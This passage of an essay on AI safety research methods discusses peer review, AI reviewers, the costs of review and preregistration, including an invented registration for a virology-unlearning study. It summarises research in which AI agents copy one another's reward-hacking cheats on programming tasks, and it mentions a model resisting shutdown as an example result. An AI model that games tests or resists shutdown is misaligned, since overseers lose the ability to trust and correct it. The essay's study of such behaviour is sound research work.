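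A track like this would reward the work that has done most to correct safety claims, but it would also reward critics for calling a partial correction a refutation. The defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented ranged from useless to slightly helpful, yet a critic looking for a strong title could have called them all "broken". Reviewers would need to check the critic's wording as carefully as the original paper's. They should also invite the original team to reply, since it is the most likely to notice a mistake in the new attack.

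### Can reviewers judge what matters for safety?

Funders and many journals also want reviewers to say whether research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how well people and AI models make a similar judgement. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety research in response to 45 questions. For each question, four safety researchers from a group of ten scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in the field.

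Before the discussions, when a researcher preferred one proposal to another, a researcher from the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't help, since Baig and colleagues report 49% agreement across all judgments afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgments that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, which were fewer than one in five.

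The benchmark uses only the easier cases. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on 77% of the remaining 92 pairs. This figure therefore measures agreement when one proposal seems clearly better, but reviewers often face less clear cases.

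Low agreement doesn't mean that every researcher is guessing. Suppose one proposal really is better, each researcher picks it with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

*a* = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²,

which gives

*q* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2.

Agreement of 53% would mean each researcher is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 68% would mean each is right 80% of the time. The first estimate is very uncertain, because 53% agreement in 370 comparisons is compatible with anything from guessing to about 70% accuracy. Both estimates could also be too high, because researchers who share a prejudice can agree on a wrong answer.

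Reviewers have some advantages over the researchers in the *TASTE* study, who had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them. That is about ten minutes per proposal, as a commenter on the forum version pointed out. A reviewer can spend hours on a paper and can also see its results. But reviewers often disagree about whether a problem will matter for future AI systems, and results don't settle that.

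#### What AI models can add

AI models do worse than people on this benchmark. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the 92 pairs. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they are among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could do as well as people.

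Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same one. The models tended to reward a proposal for answering its question closely, although their instructions told them not to focus on this. A model that reviews papers might similarly give credit to a method for fitting the paper's motivation, even when the motivation is the doubtful part.

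Models do much better when an experiment can settle the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models designed experiments to solve fixed research problems. The best model, Opus 5.5, used computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts.

Trials of AI in peer review support the same conclusion. For the 2026 conference of AAAI, an AI association, an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review, for less than $1 each. According to the Alignment Journal's summary, people rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine qualities, and one of the largest differences was in finding technical errors. The AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance. Only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

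The journal's plans fit these strengths. Before a paper goes to reviewers, an AI system will look for mistakes that an editor can check quickly. Another will suggest reviewers, and a bad suggestion does little harm because the editor can ignore it. Authors and reviewers may use whatever AI tools they like. If the journal commissions an AI report on a paper, reviewers will probably see it only after submitting their own reviews, so that it doesn't influence their first impression. ICML was stricter in 2026, when one of its policies banned language models from reviewing and another allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text, but not for judging the work.

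AI could also help reviewers check claims without replacing their judgment. In 2025, ICLR tested an AI assistant that privately suggested improvements to more than 20,000 reviews. About 27% of the reviewers who got suggestions revised their reviews, and in blind comparisons, people preferred the revised version 89% of the time. A similar assistant could pick out the strongest claim in a paper's abstract and prompt the reviewer to identify which experiment supports it.

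### What it would cost

The Alignment Journal's managing editors think it reasonable to spend an average of about $3,000 per paper on reviewers. At that rate, paying reviewers for the 999 safety papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted in 2026 would have cost about $3 million, not counting rejected papers. Paying them for every paper in the AAAI trial would have cost $69 million. Conferences could instead pay only for reviewers' abstracts. At the $300 each in the journal's sample schedule, abstracts for all 999 papers would have cost about $300,000.

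Some of Navaie's duties are far more expensive, such as having at least one independent team try to break the result behind any major safety claim. The journal's founders estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so even a replication at a fifth of that would cost $10,000 to $40,000. That is reasonable for evidence a company will use to release a model, but few university teams could pay it for every paper.

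Authors may also learn to fill in the required sections without thinking. Lin and Liu expect this and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from perfunctory ones. However, they supply templates for authors to copy, which would help newcomers but make empty sections easier to write. Navaie suggests spot audits and independent checks of papers drawn by lottery. A shorter requirement might be harder to fake. If authors had to name the most important untested step between their result and the benefit they promise, a reviewer could see at once whether the answer was specific to the paper.

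Strict rules could also discourage early ideas, which seldom have much evidence behind them. Navaie's code sets lighter requirements for exploratory work, whose authors need only label their conjectures, keep a list of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. It requires adversarial testing or independent replication once authors claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. Authors could still avoid these requirements by writing that a method "may reduce" the risk, so reviewers would have to decide whether the hedge is sincere.

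Judgments of importance are a bigger threat to early work. The Alignment Journal doesn't accept a paper merely because it could be useful to someone at some time, and refers such papers to venues that require only correctness. If each of three reviewers picks the better of two proposals 62% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote picks it only about 68% of the time. Reviewers who reject early ideas as unimportant for safety will therefore often reject the wrong ones. TMLR's rule avoids much of this problem because an author can publish an untested idea there by claiming no more than the evidence supports.

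## Would preregistration bring claims and results closer?

Preregistration would probably make reported results more reliable, but by itself it would do little about exaggerated safety claims. Authors who preregister a study record their hypotheses, tests and criteria for success before they see the results. This makes it harder to change the question afterwards or leave out failed tests. But the plan usually covers only the analysis, so authors can follow it exactly and still claim in the introduction that their work will prevent disasters.

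### How preregistration works

In the simplest form of preregistration, authors upload a plan to an online repository, which dates it and keeps a permanent record. They may depart from the plan later but should explain why. *Practical routes to preregistration* (Binney, Smith and colleagues, 2025) warns that few if any journals require reviewers to compare the plan with the finished paper.

A registered report is stricter than preregistration alone, because a journal decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes the steps.

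1. The authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan.
2. Reviewers suggest changes. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan.
3. The authors register the approved plan and run the study.
4. They submit the full paper, labelling any analyses they hadn't planned. Reviewers check that the authors followed the plan and that the evidence supports the conclusions. They can't reject the paper because the results are disappointing.

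Both forms guard against fitting hypotheses to results. For example, a team might test a probe on six kinds of lie, find that it works on one, and write the paper as if detecting that kind had been the question from the start. Both forms also make selective reporting easier to detect, since readers can see which planned tests are missing from the paper.

A third problem, especially serious in AI research, is that teams can choose the model, prompt and settings after seeing which combination gives the result they want. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), an ICML position paper, reports a test of whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an initial number influence a later estimate. Combining nine models, three system prompts, five questions and several other reasonable choices gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some versions showed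 stronger anchoring than people usually do, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have reported any of these conclusions by picking a few versions.

### Evidence from other sciences

The best-known comparison comes from psychology. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

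This comparison was observational, since nobody assigned studies to either format at random. Chambers and Tzavella point out that authors may use registered reports to test riskier hypotheses, since the journal will publish the result either way, and that the format may attract more careful researchers. The two formats can also cover different subjects. Binney and colleagues found that nearly half of the ordinary articles in the journal *Cortex* were studies of people with neuropsychological conditions, compared with only one of 62 registered reports.

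A rough calculation also suggests that unpublished failures can't explain the whole difference. Suppose ordinary studies also support 44% of their hypotheses, and that all the positive results and a share *x* of the negative ones are published. The share of published results that are positive is then

0.44 / (0.44 + 0.56*x*).

This reaches 96% only if *x* is about 0.03, which means only about one negative result in 30 would appear. Flexible analysis and differences between the hypotheses probably explain part of the gap.

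An older comparison, from parapsychology, avoids some of these problems because the registered reports and ordinary papers appeared in the same journal and tested claims about psychic powers. *Registered reports* (2019), by Wiseman and colleagues, found that 28.4% of the tests in ordinary papers were statistically significant, compared with 8.4% in registered reports. If psychic powers don't exist, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance at the usual threshold. The rate in registered reports is consistent with that, but the rate in ordinary papers is far too high. Although authors still chose their format, this is fairly good evidence that ordinary publishing produces false positives.

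Uploading a plan without a journal's promise to publish seems to do less. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies, none of them registered reports, with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. On average, 69% of the results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The comparison is imperfect because the team counted only planned hypotheses in the preregistered studies but nearly every result in the others. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116.

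These studies counted positive results but did not check whether papers described them accurately. They suggest that journals that accept studies before seeing the results would publish more reports of failed safety methods, but not that papers on successful methods would make more modest claims.

### What machine-learning researchers have tried

Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) organized a NeurIPS workshop, *The pre-registration experiment*, which reviewed research plans before the results existed. They objected to a system that mainly rewards researchers for beating the previous best score. The following year's event, *The pre-registration workshop*, added that researchers often leave out negative results, so other groups waste time repeating the same failures. Its call for papers, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, says authors would present their plans at the workshop and could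 later submit a paper with the results to a proceedings series. The 2020 workshop's papers appeared in the same series.

The format doesn't seem to have spread to the main conferences. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI venues didn't require preregistration, and in 2026 Vaccaro was still asking them to consider a separate track for preregistered studies.

Some researchers have preregistered their work, including Navaie for the audit of alignment papers. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) reports a negative result from a project that saved dated plans in a public repository. According to the paper, a script meant to enforce the procedure apparently never ran, so it would not have stopped the team from breaking its own rules, though readers can still check the dates.

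#### A template for experiments with AI agents

Vaccaro's template adds the choices that are specific to AI research to an ordinary preregistration form.

| Part of the template | What authors record before the experiment |
|---|---|
| Models and settings | The exact model version, the settings that control randomness, and limits on length and retries |
| Prompts | The full text of every prompt |
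| Pilot tests | How many prompts and models they have already tried, and whether the results influenced the hypotheses |
| Main analysis | The main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it |
| Exclusions | What they will do with refusals and unusable answers |
| Robustness checks | Every variation they will test, with a commitment to report them all |
| Declaration | Confirmation that data collection hasn't begun |

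The template would suit demonstrations of bad behaviour, where a small change to a prompt can determine whether a model misbehaves. Researchers working on unlearning or robustness would also need to register a threat model and a baseline.

#### A register for safety research

Aaron Scher considered a register for the whole field in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. Researchers would submit their plans to it, ideally with a guarantee that a linked journal would publish the results. Other teams could then avoid ideas that had already failed, and AI systems might eventually use thousands of small negative results to predict how new models will behave.

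Scher decided that preregistration probably wasn't a very good idea. A failed experiment is informative only if the researchers were competent, so someone would have to review the work, and good reviewers might have better uses for their time. Gaps in the register could also point people towards research that others had left out because it was dangerous. Scher suggested cheaper alternatives, such as small grants for writing up negative results. These doubts are mostly about the effort of covering a whole field, and apply less to preregistering a few experiments that support major safety claims.

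#### Seventeen preregistered experiments

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows both the value and the limits of preregistration. Vaid tested whether AI agents copy one another's cheating on programming tasks. Before each of 17 experiments, Vaid recorded the design, sample size, main outcome, comparisons, analysis code and expected range for each result. Vaid planned the pooled analysis only after running the experiments, but discloses this and treats the separate tests as the confirmatory results.

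Vaid had predicted that agents would copy a cheat because the system had accepted it. They were much more likely to copy an accepted cheat than a rejected one, but most of them copied the rejected one too. The paper reports both findings. The protocols will become public only when the article is published, so until then readers have to trust Vaid's account of what was planned and when.

The abstract is less complete than the analysis. It concludes that "mere exposure can spread misaligned behavior among AI agents", but omits that Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It also describes how cheating spread through networks of 256 agents, but omits that this happened on only one of two problems. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Vaid reports both facts in the main text, and the word "can" keeps the conclusion accurate, but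 someone who reads only the abstract will probably think the effect is more general than it was.

### Registering the claim as well as the test

The main limit of preregistration is that it constrains a paper's analysis but not the claims in its introduction. A paper's main conclusion can also fall outside the preregistration. The psychology magazine Spiegeloog describes a paper in which Protzko and colleagues argued that rigorous methods make findings easier to replicate. They had preregistered their analysis of the replications, but the magazine could find no preregistration of that central claim.

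Registered reports fix the introduction in advance. One journal's *Registered Reports Guidelines* require reviewers to check that the final introduction, rationale and hypotheses match the approved versions. This stops authors from rewriting their motivation to suit the results, but it doesn't test whether the motivation is sound. If reviewers approve an introduction containing a promise to prevent catastrophes, the promise stays in the paper even if the experiment fails.

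Authors could close this gap by also registering what each possible result would mean for safety.

#### An invented registration

Suppose a team has a method for removing dangerous virology knowledge from a model that anyone can download. Before unlearning, the model gives correct written answers to 60% of 1,000 test questions. The team registers the following plan.

- **Threat model:** The attacker can download the model and spend up to $2,000 on retraining it, but has no text that contains the answers.
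- **Baseline:** The team will apply RMU, the older unlearning method, to the same model. It will claim an improvement only if the new method's accuracy after an attack is at least ten percentage points lower.
- **Accuracy ceiling:** After the attack, the whole 95% interval for the model's accuracy must be below 20%. With 1,000 questions, this means a score of about 17.5% or less.
- **Independent test:** Another team will choose and run the attacks after the method is final, with the same budget for both methods.

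The registration also lists the claims that each result would permit.

| Accuracy after the attack: new method, RMU | What the paper may claim |
|---|---|
| 15%, 50% | The method withstood an independent attack with a $2,000 budget and did better than RMU. It could help protect open models from attackers with similar resources. |
| 15%, 17% | The method withstood the attack, but so did RMU. |
| 19%, 50% | The method did better than RMU. It is unclear whether it met the ceiling, because the interval runs from about 17% to 21%. |
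| 35%, 50% | The method did better than RMU but failed to provide the promised protection. |
| 55%, 50% | Retraining for $2,000 or less restored most of the lost accuracy, and the method did no better than RMU. |
| No independent test | The method lowered accuracy in the team's own tests. Its resistance to attack is unknown. |

None of these results would let the team claim that the knowledge is gone or that the method has reduced harm, because the experiment tests neither.

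The team could still choose an easy test, such as a ceiling of 50%, which would offer little protection. Preregistration reveals a lenient ceiling but doesn't prevent one, so the team should explain its choice. For example, it could base the ceiling on how a model trained without the dangerous text scores after the same attack. If the study were a registered report, reviewers could ask for a lower ceiling before the experiment began.

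### Objections and replies

Much good research is exploratory. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders to look for features that nobody expected can't list those features beforehand. Vaccaro replies that authors may explore as much as they like if they label the work exploratory, and can then test a surprising finding in a new preregistered study. For example, a team could look for features related to deception without preregistering, but would register a test before claiming that one of them detects lies. This seems reasonable, as long as conferences don't treat exploratory papers as inferior.

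Preregistration is also easy to cheat. Running an experiment on a language model may take a minute and cost a dollar, so a team can try hundreds of versions in private and then register the one that worked. Some economists have therefore questioned whether preregistering such experiments has any point. Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because cost no longer limits how many versions people try, and asks authors to disclose their pilot tests. A dishonest author can lie about those tests, but a false statement on the record is riskier than an omission. The independent test in the invented example gives better protection, since the team can't rehearse against attacks that someone else hasn't chosen yet.

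In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) suggest another way to prevent rehearsal. Researchers finish their procedure on current models, register it with rules for which future models qualify, and then run it on the first qualifying model released. This also helps with the objection that models change too quickly for preregistration, because the plan doesn't depend on a model that may soon be obsolete. In the period they studied, the median wait after registering on a random day would have been 10.3 days.

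Researchers tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged which of two daily food logs had fewer calories. The later day had fewer about half the time, so the team counted a false effect for any set-up in which the model picked the later day at least 53% of the time. Of 44 false effects, 32 (73%) disappeared on the next model. In the other task, 74% disappeared, and in a preregistered trial, six of seven did.

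The method seems good at removing flukes, but these results are weaker evidence that it stops a prompt designed to mislead many models. A model that guessed on 100 pairs of food logs would score below 53% about 69% of the time, so many of the false effects were probably flukes that would have disappeared in any new test. Only two of the 44 reached 59%, the level an ordinary significance test would require.

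Checking a result on a new model needs care in safety research, where the model is often what researchers are studying. Thomas and colleagues use models as measuring instruments, so a real effect in the food logs should persist when the model changes. But if one model resists shutdown and the next doesn't, the first result may still be true. A team making a claim about a particular model should register a new test of that model, and use the next model to find out whether the claim generalizes.

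Companies that worry a public plan would reveal their research to competitors can register one privately. According to Binney and colleagues, the Open Science Framework lets authors keep a plan private for up to four years, and AsPredicted lets them do so indefinitely. But if plans can stay private indefinitely, a company could register ten different predictions and reveal only the one that came true. A company that cites a preregistered result as evidence of safety should therefore publish the plan at the same time and disclose how many other plans it registered for the same question.
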